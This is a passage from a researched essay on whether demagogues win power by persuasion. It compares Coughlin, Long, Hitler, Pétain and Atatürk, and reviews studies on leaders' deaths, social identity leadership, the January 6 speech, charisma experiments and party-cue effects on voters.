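| April 1931 | CBS and NBC | CBS refused to renew his contract and NBC would not take him; he bought time on 11 independent stations |
| End of 1934 | Independent stations | More than 30 were carrying him |
| 1939 | National Association of Broadcasters | Adopted a rule against selling time for controversial talks; he was off the air in 1940 |
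| 1942 | Federal government | The FBI raided his church, and the postal service stopped carrying his newspaper |
| 1 May 1942 | Archbishop Edward Mooney of Detroit | Ordered him to stop all activity outside his parish |

The network's refusal to air Coughlin failed in 1931 because other stations wanted his money and audience. The 1939 rule covered most of the industry, so it worked. The Church had also changed its position. Coughlin's first bishop, Michael Gallagher, had discussed the sermons with him and encouraged him. According to Mirror News' *A Look Back at the History of Father Coughlin*, Mooney threatened to remove Coughlin from the priesthood if he disobeyed the order, and Coughlin obeyed. He remained a parish priest until 1966.

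### Long's machine and his clubs

Long is a different test because he gained power, though only in Louisiana. He became governor in 1928 and entered the U.S. Senate in 1932, but continued to control the state from Washington through a loyal governor, Oscar Allen. Brinkley thinks Long's control was so nearly total that there was some justification for calling him a dictator.

Long's power rested on his organization as well as his speeches. The organization gave out state jobs and took political contributions from jobholders' salaries. It also provided roads and free schoolbooks. Sam Jones, who beat the organization in the 1940 election for governor, admitted that it owed much of its strength to earlier politicians' neglect of the state's social needs. Long also used the legislature against his remaining enemies. In September 1935, for example, he proposed moving a hostile judge, Benjamin Pavy,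 into a new district where the organization could defeat him.

Outside Louisiana, Long relied on radio and the Share Our Wealth Society, which he founded in February 1934. The society called for limits on large fortunes and a guaranteed minimum of property and income for every family. An average broadcast drew up to 60,000 letters through the network and more through his Senate office. By the end of March 1935 his chief organizer, Gerald L. K. Smith, was claiming that the society had more than five million members and that 20,000 more were joining each day.

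Nobody could check these figures, and there are good reasons to distrust them. Smith handed out membership forms at his speeches and collected them before he left, so a "member" might have done nothing more than fill in a form. The national office often did not know who its local leaders were. In St. Louis, one energetic organizer set up clubs across the city, but he sold books that Long had sent to be given away and fell out with headquarters. When he quit, Long's movement there virtually disappeared.

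The behavior of rival politicians is better evidence of Long's popularity. Theodore Bilbo, who ran for the Senate in Mississippi in 1934, despised Long and began his campaign by attacking him. After supporters warned that this would lose him votes, Bilbo stopped, added wealth redistribution to his platform, and told a rally that every man should be a king, an echo of Long's slogan. Bilbo had much to lose by misjudging Mississippi voters, so his reversal suggests that Long had a real following there.

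But Long's supporters did not necessarily want him as president. A Share Our Wealth club in Allston, Massachusetts, wrote to Roosevelt in 1935 that it would support his re-election whatever Long decided to do.

### Why Germany was different

The American party system made it harder to turn a minority following into power. Lemke's 892,378 votes won him no states. In 1928 the Nazis had won only about 810,000 votes, but these gave them 12 seats in parliament and a base from which to grow. By late 1932 they could help block any government that needed a parliamentary majority, whereas an American president can stay in office without a majority in Congress. A demagogue could still rise through a major party, however. Long had taken over Louisiana by winning Democratic primaries, and he hinted to other senators that he might enter the party's presidential primaries in 1936.

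Roosevelt also responded to the grievances Long and Coughlin were using. In 1935 he signed laws that created old-age pensions, protected unions and raised taxes on the rich. A new agency, the Works Progress Administration, eventually employed more than three million people. In Germany, Brüning had responded to the slump by cutting spending and raising taxes. Brinkley argues that Long's and Coughlin's messages were too similar to Roosevelt's to keep their followers from leaving them for him.

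This difference has the best support, because followers' letters show them choosing between the two sides. It does not prove that policy mattered more than persuasion, since Roosevelt was also an excellent radio speaker. He had not ended the Depression either, as about ten million Americans were still unemployed in early 1935. If pressure from Long helped produce the new laws, he had some influence that election results cannot show.

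Comparing Coughlin's and Hitler's access to radio gives the strongest evidence that a great speaker needs more than airtime to win power. Coughlin had national airtime for most of a decade, but his own party won almost nothing at the polls. Hitler led the largest party in Germany before he made his first broadcast. He then became chancellor through a bargain among a few men around Hindenburg, and no comparable group could have given Long or Coughlin the presidency.

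Hitler also had thousands of trained local speakers and branches that could campaign without him. Coughlin did not want an organization like that. When a reporter in New York asked in 1935 about his local representatives, he replied, "I am the Union for Social Justice." He then spent much of the summer on vacation. Long was a far better organizer, but the organization he controlled was in Louisiana. His national clubs mostly followed the interests of whoever ran them locally.

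### What Long's death leaves unknown

In September 1935 Carl Weiss, a doctor and the son-in-law of Judge Pavy, shot Long in the state capitol. Long died two days later. His allies in Louisiana soon made peace with Roosevelt in return for federal jobs and an end to investigations of their finances. Smith tried to keep the Share Our Wealth Society going, but he had no money and no access to its mailing lists.

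Lemke's defeat is therefore weak evidence of how Long would have done, because Long had a record in office, the backing of his state, and far more appeal. James Farley, the Democratic Party's chairman, later wrote that a private poll in 1935 had suggested Long could win three to four million votes as a third-party candidate. The poll came before most of that year's new laws took effect, and support for third parties often shrinks as an election approaches. Roosevelt won in 1936 by about 11 million votes, so losing even four million votes to Long would probably not have changed the result.

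Long did not expect to win in 1936. According to Brinkley, he apparently hoped to draw enough votes from Roosevelt to elect a conservative Republican, under whom conditions would get so bad that the country would turn to Long in 1940, when he would be 46. That plan depended on a deeper depression and a weaker rival, and he could not create either by speaking. He might have built a real national organization in those five years, or the war might have made his program irrelevant.

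## Whether the individual leader makes a difference

Huey Long's national movement faded soon after his death, although the Depression, which had helped it grow, continued. This suggests that some leaders are hard to replace, but one case is weak evidence. The historian John Keegan thought the political history of the twentieth century could be found in the biographies of six men, including Hitler. Leo Tolstoy, by contrast, thought that famous leaders had almost no influence on events and were only labels for them.

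The question is hard partly because a leader can matter in different ways. He can choose what a government or party does. He can hold followers together and build institutions that keep working in his absence. Or he can persuade people to believe or want something new. A dictator who starts a war that his rivals would have avoided has changed history even if he is a dull speaker. Evidence that leaders matter therefore does not by itself support the theory that demagogues win power through persuasion.

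### Deaths in office

Ordinary changes of leader are a poor test of whether leaders affect the economy, because a bad economy can remove a leader from office. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) instead examines 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accidents between 1945 and 2000. The timing of a heart attack or a plane crash should have little to do with economic growth, and the paper found that growth did not predict when leaders died.

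For each death, they compared average growth in the five years before and the five years after. A successor may be better or worse, so they did not expect growth to rise or fall on average. But if leaders matter, the changes should be unusually large in one direction or the other. In simplified form, their measure is

J = average of (change in growth)² / (2σ² / T)

Here σ² is the normal year-to-year variance of growth in the country, and T is the five years on each side of the death. If leaders make no difference, J should be about 1. The size of the effect then follows from

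θ = √((J − 1) × σ² / T)

θ is how much a leader who is one standard deviation better adds to yearly growth, assuming that a successor's quality is unrelated to his predecessor's. With J at 1.312 and σ at about 6 percentage points, θ is about 1.5 percentage points a year, which is very large for economic growth.

| Leaders who died | Number | J | Chance of a J this high if leaders made no difference |
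|---|---|---|---|
| All | 57 | 1.312 | 5.7% |
| In office at least two years | 47 | 1.392 | 3.9% |
| Autocrats | 29 | 1.621 | 1.9% |
| Democrats | 22 | 1.000 | 46% |

A second test, which ranks each change in growth against others in the same country, gives stronger evidence for all leaders (1.7%). When Jones and Olken pretended that the leaders had died five or six years earlier, they found nothing unusual.

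For autocrats, θ, the estimated effect of leader quality on annual growth, is about 2.1 percentage points. China's economy grew by an average of 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% a year after his death. Among autocrats, the effect was strong in the nine regimes without political parties and undetectable in the 15 with them. Jones and Olken conclude, in line with Weber, that leaders matter where institutions are weak.

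The contrast between autocrats and democrats is less certain than the table suggests. By a rough calculation from the published figures, a gap this large between the two values of J would arise by chance more than 10% of the time if leaders mattered equally in both groups. It is also hard to say which leaders made the difference, since *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) found that few individual leaders had a statistically significant effect on growth.

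These deaths are mainly evidence about the effects of leaders' decisions. Inflation changed after autocrats died, for example, but a new ruler can change monetary policy without persuading the public. The study also covers only leaders already in office, so it cannot show how they got there.

Assassinations offer a similar test, because luck often determines whether an attempt succeeds. In November 1939, Hitler left a Munich beer hall minutes before a bomb exploded near where he had been speaking. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) compared successful attempts on world leaders since 1875 with failed ones. Reason's *Kill Joy* reports the totals as 298 attempts and 59 deaths. Countries were 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after an attempt failed.

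This suggests that some autocrats were holding their regimes together, which is closer to organizing than to persuasion. But part of the gap could come from the failed attempts, since an autocrat who survives one may tighten his control.

### Pétain and the veterans of Verdun

In July 1940, after Germany had defeated France, the French parliament voted full powers to Philippe Pétain, an 84-year-old marshal famous for saving France at the Battle of Verdun in 1916. His authoritarian Vichy regime collaborated with the Nazis until 1944.

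In *Heroes and Villains* (2023), Cagé, Dagorret and colleagues studied whether Pétain's reputation helped make collaboration acceptable. The French army rotated its regiments through Verdun to rest them, so it was largely arbitrary which ones arrived during his two months or so in direct command. About 57% of municipalities were home to a regiment that served under him at Verdun, and these municipalities had voted much like the others in 1914.

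Cagé and colleagues used a French intelligence list of about 95,000 collaborators and found 7 to 9% more collaborators per resident in these municipalities than in similar ones in the same department. The municipalities had also moved to the right between the wars. In the first round of the 1936 election, their vote for the right was 7.7% higher. Pétain spoke against the left-wing Popular Front in a front-page interview two days before the second round, and the municipalities then swung a further 7 percentage points from left to right.

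In a 2020 version of the paper, Cagé and colleagues found no similar effect for regiments that had served under Pétain elsewhere, served at Verdun after his promotion, or fought in other famous battles. Death rates at Verdun were about the same under Pétain as under his successor, so heavier losses do not seem to explain the result.

Their explanation is about trust. Anyone can say that dictatorship would be good for the nation, but listeners may suspect he just wants power. A war hero seems to have already proved that he puts the nation first, which words alone can't do, so people are readier to believe him when he supports something they would otherwise find repugnant. Veterans of Verdun had some of the same credibility and could spread Pétain's message at home. They also had a reason to stay loyal, because their own honor would lose some of its value if the public came to see him as a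 traitor.

The evidence for this explanation has serious problems. *Heroes and villains* (Gelman, 2024) reports that French historians point out that the army had mixed soldiers from different regions well before Verdun. Of the young infantrymen recruited in Châteauroux who died by the end of 1916, only 10% were serving in the town's own regiment. The historians also distrust the list of collaborators, because it names only 9,403 members of a fascist party that had an estimated 40,000 to 50,000.

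Cagé and colleagues replied that the mixing of soldiers would make them underestimate the effect. Gelman agrees that this holds on average if the mixing was unrelated to later collaboration. But a weaker signal is easier to confuse with chance or with other differences between regions. The average municipality had only 2.4 names on the list, so the result might reflect how the list was compiled. Gelman also quotes David Weakliem, who sees "only weak evidence, at best" that service under Pétain increased collaboration.

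The election results depend on matching towns to regiments, though not on the list. The study is therefore suggestive evidence that a hero can persuade, and its argument about trust is more convincing than its measurement of trust.

A loose parallel in Germany is Hindenburg, another general famous for his victories in the First World War. He beat Hitler in the presidential election of April 1932 without campaigning. His reputation helped, but many Social Democrats and Catholics voted for him simply to stop Hitler.

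### Atatürk's visits

The travels of Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, are a closer comparison to Hitler's speaking tours because he went around the country to promote his program in person. That program included replacing words of Arabic and Persian origin with "Pure Turkish" ones. First names in Turkey are common nouns, so *Charismatic Leaders and Nation-Building* (Assouad, 2021) uses birth records to identify where parents chose names from the new vocabulary.

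Between 1923 and 1938, Atatürk visited 154 of the 973 districts in Assouad's data. He favored large and developed places, which might have adopted the names faster even without a visit. Assouad therefore also took the 272 districts that lay along his routes but were not his destinations, and compared the 92 where he had stopped with the rest.

A visit by Atatürk raised the share of newborns with Pure Turkish names by 0.45 percentage points, a 7% increase over its previous level. The effect grew to almost 1.5 points after fifteen years and disappeared after about twenty-five. The results were similar for the districts along his routes.

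Atatürk seems to have achieved this mainly through local elites. The effect was stronger where he met officials and other prominent people, and weak where he met only crowds. His visits also made it more likely that his party would open a "People's House", a community center that taught the regime's ideas. These centers also spread the new names, mostly in places he had already visited. *Charismatic Leaders and Nation-Building* (Assouad, 2023) concludes that the institutions the visits led to explain the effect better than the visits themselves. This is evidence that Atatürk's influence came from organizing, and from persuading a few influential people more than crowds.

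Atatürk's personal standing may still have mattered. An earlier version of *Charismatic Leaders and Nation Building* (Assouad, 2020) found that he spread the new language more effectively than his prime minister, İsmet İnönü. That version also found that places with old nationalist clubs did not drive the effect, but the 2021 version found a stronger effect there. So it is unclear how much Atatürk was activating existing nationalism.

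The names do not show what parents believed. Some may have admired the program, while others may have wanted to help their children's careers or feared the regime. Kurdish areas adopted the new names more in the short run, which Assouad reads as a sign of fear and forced assimilation.

The difference in effectiveness between Atatürk's visits and Hitler's is smaller than it looks. Hitler's visits had little measurable effect on the vote before 1933, but Assouad's 7% for Atatürk is less than half a percentage point, and Selb and Munzert could not have reliably detected an effect that small for Hitler. Atatürk also had advantages that Hitler lacked as a campaigner. He already ruled the country, faced no legal rival for most of the period, and could follow a visit with a permanent institution.

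### Whether Hitler was replaceable

The best evidence that Hitler mattered as an organizer is what happened to his movement while he was in prison for most of 1924. It split into factions. Erich Ludendorff, a famous First World War general, and Gregor Strasser allied with nationalists from northern Germany, while some of Hitler's Munich followers formed a rival group. That summer Hitler gave up the leadership for the rest of his sentence and declined to settle the quarrel. The far-right list that included the Nazis fell from 6.5% of the vote in May to 3.0% in December. When Hitler refounded the party in February 1925, many members of both factions accepted him as leader.

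The split is better evidence than the lost votes, because the economy was recovering and the far right would probably have lost support anyway. Hitler also did not want anyone else to unite the movement while he was in prison. Once he was back in charge, he could hold the movement together, but for years he could not make it large.

The obvious substitutes for Hitler did badly in elections. Ludendorff ran for president in March 1925 with Nazi support and won 1.1%, so a military reputation did not guarantee votes. Alfred Hugenberg, who led the nationalist DNVP from 1928, owned newspapers and a film company and could exploit the same Depression. But his party fell from 14.2% in 1928 to 5.9% in July 1932, as many of its voters moved to the Nazis. Hugenberg was a poor speaker, so his failure is some of the better evidence that Hitler's personal appeal mattered. However, the DNVP also had close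 ties to landowners and the old elite and lacked the Nazis' local organization, so the comparison can't isolate the leader's effect.

In 1932 Hitler held out for the chancellorship, which another Nazi leader might not have done. Strasser, who ran the party organization, favored taking a share of government before the party lost more votes and ran out of money. Under him, the Nazis might have entered a cabinet as junior partners. But by the end of the year Hitler's refusal looked like a disaster, and it succeeded only because Papen won Hindenburg over in January.

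Hitler's skill as a speaker may have mattered more inside the party than in elections. The day after Strasser resigned his offices in December 1932, Hitler spoke to the party's deputies and senior officials, and they declared their loyalty to him. If these few hundred people had left with Strasser, the party might have broken up, whereas losing as many ordinary voters would have made no difference. The speech may not have been decisive, though, because they also owed Hitler their positions.

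Whether another nationalist could have filled Hitler's role depends on what the role includes. Kershaw and Turner both thought Germany could have become authoritarian without him. The historian A. J. P. Taylor went further, arguing that Hitler's foreign policy aims largely matched those of earlier German governments. Hans Mommsen called Hitler in some respects a weak dictator and put more emphasis on the rival officials and agencies that pushed the regime to extremes. If Taylor and Mommsen were right, replacing Hitler would have changed less than most people assume. Milton Himmelfarb took the opposite view in his essay *No Hitler, No Holocaust*.

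The conduct of other German nationalists supports Himmelfarb's side, at least on the war. Ludwig Beck, the army's chief of staff, also wanted a stronger Germany, but he resigned in August 1938 because he opposed Hitler's plan to attack Czechoslovakia. Another nationalist leader would probably have rearmed and might well have ended democracy, but he is much less likely to have chosen the same war and the same genocide. By then Hitler mattered mostly for his decisions, and he could give orders to people he had never persuaded.

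## How leaders win followers by speaking for a group

In the 1920s Hitler could not order anyone to follow him, so his followers must have had other reasons. One explanation from social psychology is that people follow a leader who seems to speak for a group they belong to. Haslam, Reicher and Platow set out this theory in *The New Psychology of Leadership* (2011).

The theory starts from social identity, the part of a person's sense of self that comes from belonging to groups. The same woman may think of herself as a Democrat on election night and as a fan at a baseball game. In *Rethinking the Psychology of Leadership*, Haslam and Reicher (2016) argue that when people think of themselves as group members, they trust other members more and look to them for how to react to events. They listen most to the members who best represent what makes the group distinctive. In a group that prides itself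 on courage, for example, the most representative member is unusually brave rather than average.

According to this theory, a leader gains influence when followers see him as one of them and believe he is working for the group, not for himself or for outsiders. He also defines what the group is and builds practices that make his definition feel real. Haslam and Reicher give the 1934 Nazi rally at Nuremberg as an example. Hitler walked between rows of disciplined followers and climbed to a platform above them, so the crowd acted out the Nazi idea of a united people under one leader.

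Like Weber, Haslam and Reicher think charisma depends on followers, but they add that followers see it mainly in leaders who represent their group. This would explain why a speaker can excite one audience but not another. *Examining the role of Donald Trump and his supporters* (Haslam, Reicher and colleagues, 2022) cites an old observation that a demagogue who stirs up a crowd is unlikely to have the same effect on the riot police facing it.

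### Roosevelt as an "entrepreneur of identity"

A leader can make himself fit a group by changing how he describes the group, himself and his proposals until they match. *Shared social identity in leadership* (Reicher, Haslam and Platow, 2018) calls such a leader an "entrepreneur of identity".

Franklin Roosevelt, whose legs were paralyzed, is one example. During the 1932 campaign his advisers begged him not to tour the country by train, because voters would see how badly he walked. He went anyway, dragged himself from the train to the podium in town after town, and spoke of a country that could overcome economic paralysis.

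Roosevelt's inaugural address of March 1933 used the same idea. Haslam and colleagues think leaders must tell followers who "we" are, what stands in our way, and what we are going to do, and the address did all three. Roosevelt described Americans as a great nation that would revive and prosper. The obstacle was fear, which "paralyzes needed efforts to convert retreat into advance", and he was himself evidence that a paralyzed person could still advance. He also blamed the bankers, whom he compared to the money changers in the biblical temple. He then asked Americans to move forward like a trained and loyal army. Most of his listeners already knew the Bible story and remembered the First World War.

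This is a good description of the speech, but it does not show that the speech won anyone over. Roosevelt had already won over 57% of the vote, after three years of depression under his opponent. Haslam and Reicher also attribute John F. Kennedy's success to hiding his own serious illness and presenting himself as the face of a young, vigorous nation. Because their theory can explain a leader's success whether he displays a disability or hides one, it needs better evidence than famous speeches.

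### Experiments and surveys

Platow, van Knippenberg and colleagues ran two experiments for *A special gift we bestow on you for being representative of us*. In one, 203 participants rated leaders who represented their group well as more charismatic and more persuasive. In the other, with 220 participants, leaders with traits typical of the group got fairly high charisma ratings whatever kind of appeal they made. Leaders with traits typical of a rival group got such ratings only if they appealed to the group instead of offering followers an exchange. An outsider, perhaps even an AI, may therefore partly overcome this disadvantage by talking about the group.

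In-Mind's *‘The Vision Thing’* describes studies in which the way a group selected its leader suggested that he was either similar to the members or fundamentally different from them. Followers were much less willing to support a leader who seemed different, and the group performed worse. According to Haslam and colleagues, reviews that pool many studies also find that leaders who are more representative of their group get more support, including in experiments where researchers controlled how representative the leader seemed.

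The evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. Social Science Space's *Leadership and Identity in Combating COVID* (2020) reports that in Australian elections since 1901, winning candidates said "we", "us" or "our" once every 79 words and losing candidates once every 136. The pronouns may not have won votes. A prime minister with a popular record can say "we" about everything the government has done, while a challenger has less to claim.

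Research in more than 20 countries has found that the four parts of the theory together predict how much support leaders get from followers. But someone who likes her boss will probably say both that he is "one of us" and that she supports him, so the ratings may partly measure liking. Verhagen's (2007) thesis examined a related question, how much "social attraction" contributes to charisma. *Just Words?* (Antonakis, d'Adda and colleagues, 2021) criticizes charisma questionnaires on similar grounds, because the ratings reflect many other influences on the leader and the rater, and because some questionnaires define charisma by the effects it is supposed to explain.

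Experiments avoid only part of this problem. The researchers decide how representative a leader is, but people may also like a leader more for resembling their own group.

### Charisma after success

People may also see charisma in a leader because his group has succeeded. The psychologist James Meindl and his colleagues called the habit of crediting or blaming leaders for a group's results "the romance of leadership". In experiments published in 1985, people held a company's leader more responsible for its results when they were very good or very bad. Later research found that people saw more charisma in a leader whose organization had recovered from a crisis than in one whose organization had declined. Haslam, Platow and colleagues (2001) add in *Social identity and the romance of leadership* that the leader must be "seen to be doing it for us".

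If success makes leaders look charismatic, descriptions of a demagogue's magnetism are poor evidence of why he succeeded, especially those written after he won. The growth of the Hitler myth in the 1930s fits this pattern.

### The speech of 6 January 2021

On 6 January 2021, Donald Trump told a rally in Washington that his opponents had stolen the 2020 election, which he had lost. Some of his supporters then attacked the Capitol, where Congress was meeting to certify the result. Haslam and colleagues counted 340 uses of "we", "us" and "our" in the 10,940-word speech, or one every 32 words, and 322 references to opponents as "they" or "them". Trump used the word "fight" 20 times. He told the crowd to walk to the Capitol, but he never told anyone to break in or attack the police.

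Trump's lawyers argued that the attackers had therefore acted of their own accord. Haslam and colleagues think this misunderstands leadership, because a leader defines the group and its goal, and committed followers work out for themselves how to reach it. One man in the Senate chamber said that Senator Ted Cruz, a Trump ally, "would want us to do this, so I think we're good". Another said that the president wanted them there. Some intruders told each other not to trash the place.

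Haslam and colleagues compare this with Ian Kershaw's account of Nazi government. Hitler disliked paperwork and gave few detailed instructions, and one Nazi official said it was everyone's duty to "work towards the Führer" along the lines he would wish. Adolf Eichmann, who organized deportations of Jews, advanced his career by pursuing Hitler's broad goals with initiative and zeal. Haslam and colleagues stress that they are comparing how followers behave, not equating Trump with Hitler.

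They also point to Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter urged people to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. Nobody obeyed when told they had no other choice, while an appeal to the needs of the experiment worked better. The comparison is unfair, because the experimenter said this only after gentler appeals had failed, so only the most reluctant people heard it. But a later experiment modeled on Milgram's also found the appeal to science most effective.

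*A warrant for violence* (2023) similarly argues that Trump's January 6th speech enabled violence without demanding it, by removing moral objections to extreme action. The Open University's *New analysis suggests Trump's January 6th speech did enable violence* adds that when a leader sets a goal but not a method, followers may compete to go further than each other.

It is harder to show how much the speech caused. In Haslam and colleagues' timeline, the crowd broke through the first barricades about 20 minutes before Trump finished speaking. They cite a 3 p.m. jump in online posts about unrest as a response to the speech, but the police had been overwhelmed for an hour and a half by then, so people may have been responding to the attack. Their analysis of what the protesters said relies on 64 people quoted in three news articles. They accept that they cannot establish causation, yet conclude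 that the attack would have been inconceivable without Trump's leadership. Most of the evidence for that conclusion, such as Trump having called the rally, comes from outside their analysis of the speech.

*Quantifying social media predictors of violence* tested whether changes in one factor that day helped predict later changes in another. Trump's speech and tweets predicted the level of violence and the use of weapons. This is better evidence on timing, but violence might also have risen because Congress was starting to count the votes. The study describes the crowd as "already aggrieved", and many of them had come to Washington to stop the certification. The speech therefore did far more to activate people, and probably to coordinate them, than to convert them.

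### Charisma as a skill

Antonakis and colleagues treat charisma as a way of communicating that people can learn. They list twelve tactics, including metaphors, stories, rhetorical questions, ambitious goals, gestures and an animated voice.

In 2013 they tested these tactics on 106 temporary workers in Birmingham, England, who were filling envelopes for a children's hospital's fundraising campaign. The same actor gave every group a five-minute speech with much the same content. One version contained 16 verbal tactics in 41 sentences, and the other contained 44 tactics in 48 sentences. The workers then took the envelopes home and worked unsupervised.

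| Condition | Envelopes per worker | Difference from standard speech |
|---|---|---|
| Standard speech | 231 | |
| Charismatic speech | 271 | +17% |
| Standard speech, plus 12 pence for each envelope above 220 | 278 | +20% |

A more charismatic delivery thus raised output about as much as a substantial bonus did. The evidence for this is good but not overwhelming. If the speech made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time, or 6% if workers in the same session influenced each other.

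Antonakis and colleagues followed this with a laboratory game. In each of ten rounds, four players each received 20 points and could put some into a common pool. A player's payoff was

payoff = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × (total contributions)

Every point contributed earned the group 1.6 points but returned only 0.4 points to the contributor. Before the game, players watched a video urging them to contribute. The table shows the average contribution per round.

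| How players watched | Standard speech | Charismatic speech |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 10.1 | 11.2 |
| Alone, with contributions also raising money for a children's hospital | 13.6 | 13.9 |
| Together, with the same donations | 13.6 | 16.1 |

The difference was statistically significant only among people who watched together. Antonakis and colleagues suggest that watching together created a sense of shared identity, which would bring their results close to Haslam and Reicher's theory. They also list expressing what the group feels as one of their twelve charismatic tactics. But they did not measure identity directly, and the advantage of watching together over watching alone was only marginally significant. In a separate study, adding charismatic tactics to written messages had no effect on contributions, although Antonakis and colleagues cite later research in which a charismatic text made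 online workers try harder.

These experiments show that skill can matter when the speaker, the audience and the cause stay the same. They provide little evidence about whether skill can change people's minds, because the workers had already accepted the job and few people object to helping sick children. It is harder to persuade people to abandon a party or hate a neighbor.

### How far a leader can reshape a group

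If the identity theory is right, a demagogue can do more than repeat what his followers already think. Someone who loves her country may accept a new enemy because a leader she trusts says the enemy threatens it. This falls somewhere between activation and conversion, because she draws a new conclusion from a loyalty she already had.

Reicher and colleagues argue that leaders still "do not have completely free rein". A nation's history books, statues and street names limit what a leader can plausibly say about it, and so do its members' own ideas of who they are. Trump met this limit at a 2021 rally in Alabama. His supporters there saw resistance to pandemic measures as part of their freedom, and some booed when he recommended the COVID-19 vaccine. He told them that was all right and that they had their freedoms, but the booing grew louder when he said he had taken the vaccine himself. Many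 of Coughlin's listeners likewise stayed loyal to Roosevelt after Coughlin turned against him.

The limit varies from leader to leader. In what Reicher and colleagues call authoritarian leadership, followers treat the leader as the embodiment of the group, so whatever he says becomes the group's view and anyone who disagrees becomes its enemy. Such a leader can probably change the group's views much more than a newcomer can.

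The theory's weakness is that it does not specify in advance how far that is. Whether followers accept or reject a new idea, a researcher can always explain the result afterward by saying that the idea did or did not fit their identity. To test the theory fairly, researchers would have to predict, before the leader speaks, which ideas the group will accept from him.

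## How far voters follow their leaders on policy

Experiments on party loyalty come closer to such a test, because researchers choose which position to attribute to a leader and then see whether his supporters adopt it. The attribution serves as an elite cue, a signal of where a leader or party stands, and followers may adopt the position without weighing the arguments. A leader who can change people's views this way doesn't need to be eloquent or even give reasons.

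Voters mostly agree with the politicians they support, for several possible reasons. They may have adopted the politician's views or picked a politician who already shared theirs. Politicians also adjust their positions to suit voters. Some people may tell an interviewer they agree with their party's leader when privately they don't.

### Which comes first, the leader or the policy

The political scientist Gabriel Lenz (2012), in *Follow the Leader?*, addressed this problem using surveys that interviewed the same people before and after an issue became prominent. Suppose a voter supports a candidate in the first interview but opposes his pension plan, and pensions then become the main issue in the campaign. If policy drives her vote, she should like the candidate less by the second interview, whereas if she follows him, she should still like him and now support his plan.

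Lenz found that voters rarely switched to the candidate whose policies they preferred, and more often adopted the policies of the candidate they already supported. They did judge politicians on performance. According to the press release *Voters' choices based on performance, not policy* (2012), performance outweighed policy in presidential races even when voters disagreed with the candidate's positions.

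Interviewing the same people twice shows whether their policy views or their choice of candidate changed first, but not why. *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes* (Broockman and Butler 2017) illustrates the problem with a study of the 1976 debates between Jimmy Carter and Gerald Ford. Viewers tended to adopt their candidate's position on unemployment insurance. But Carter also gave reasons for his position, presumably ones that appealed to Democrats' values. His supporters may have deferred to him or been convinced by his reasons.

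### A president on both sides of the issues

Researchers can separate these explanations by telling people a leader's position without his reasons. Donald Trump was unusually useful for this because he had taken both liberal and conservative positions on many issues. Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, used his real statements to tell some people that he supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one. If Republicans were mainly committed to conservative ideas, hearing that Trump supported a liberal policy should not have made them more likely to support it.

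The people most likely to accept Trump's position, whether liberal or conservative, were strong Republicans, people who approved of him, people who knew little about politics, and self-described conservatives. The last group is the most surprising, because their stated ideology should have made them resist his liberal positions.

Barber and Pope repeated the experiment around the 2018 midterm elections to see whether people follow their leaders less on issues they care about. For *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* (2023), they asked 978 people before the election how much they cared about 20 issues, and after it asked them about a policy on each issue. For each question, they randomly told people that Trump held the liberal position, that he held the conservative one, or nothing about him. Supporting the liberal position scored 1, opposing it scored −1, and "don't know"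 scored 0. The table shows how far the statements about Trump moved Republicans' scores, with 95% ranges in brackets.

| What Republicans read | Cared "not at all" about the issue | Cared "very much" |
|---|---|---|
| Trump holds the liberal position | +0.32 (0.17 to 0.46) | +0.22 (0.13 to 0.31) |
| Trump holds the conservative position | −0.06 (−0.20 to 0.08) | −0.18 (−0.27 to −0.10) |

A shift of 0.22 could mean that 11% of Republicans went from opposing a liberal policy to supporting it, or that 22% moved half as far, for example from opposing it to being unsure. Either is a large effect for a short statement that gives no reasons, although survey answers are much easier to change than votes.

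People who cared a lot about an issue moved about a third less when Trump took the liberal side, but they seem to have moved more when he took the conservative side. Caring about an issue therefore made Republicans harder to lead only when he departed from their party's usual position. This pattern is less certain than the overall effect. The ranges of the estimates overlap, and only 3% of all ratings of how much people cared were "not at all", so the estimates for people who did not care depend heavily on the trend among those who cared more.

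The experiment also can't separate loyalty to Trump from loyalty to the Republican Party, because a president always carries his party's label. Barber and Pope had found a similar but weaker effect of Barack Obama's positions on Democrats, which suggests the effect is not unique to Trump.

*Is it the Message or the Messenger?* (Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst 2023) compared recordings of presidents speaking about immigration with the same words read by an actor. The president's identity added to the effect of the words only when he told members of his own party something they did not expect. This may explain why Trump's liberal positions moved Republicans more than his conservative ones. Most Republicans probably assumed he was conservative already, so they learned little from hearing him take conservative positions.

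### Letters from little-known legislators

People who know they are in a study may repeat their leader's view just to show loyalty. Perhaps hundreds of survey experiments have found that party cues influence opinions, but little is known about whether the influence outlasts the survey (Tappin and Hewitt, *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*).

Broockman and Butler largely avoided the first problem and partly addressed the second by working with eight Democratic state legislators, who sent their constituents real letters on official letterhead. The researchers first surveyed voters by telephone about positions their legislator held that were likely to be unpopular in the district. The week after the letters arrived, they asked the voters for their opinions again in a seemingly unrelated survey.

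In 2013 one legislator sent some voters a letter with his position and short arguments for it, and sent others nothing. In 2014 the other seven legislators sent voters one of three letters. The first took no position on any issue. The second stated a position with hardly any justification, such as that a state pension plan would have a positive impact on residents. The third gave fuller reasons, such as the success of the existing plan for public employees and the number of Americans with no retirement savings. Other letters covered the minimum wage, marijuana, and driver's licenses for undocumented immigrants.

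The table shows the effects, in percentage points, on people who had not already agreed with their legislator.

| Letter | Share who agreed | Share who disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| 2013, short arguments (compared with no letter) | +6.5 | −6.0 |
| 2014, hardly any justification (compared with a letter taking no position) | +4.5 | −7.1 |
| 2014, fuller arguments (same comparison) | +3.2 | −3.5 |

Only the 6.5-point rise and the 7.1-point fall are statistically significant on their own. In 2014, the short letter seems to have reduced opposition more than it increased agreement.

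Fuller arguments did not appear to make the letters more persuasive, but this is not good evidence that arguments are useless. The difference between the two 2014 letters could easily be due to chance, and many people may not have read the reasons. The letters made voters only 11 to 14 percentage points more likely to identify their legislator's position correctly. If only that share of voters learned the position from the letters, the effect on them must have been several times larger than the averages in the table.

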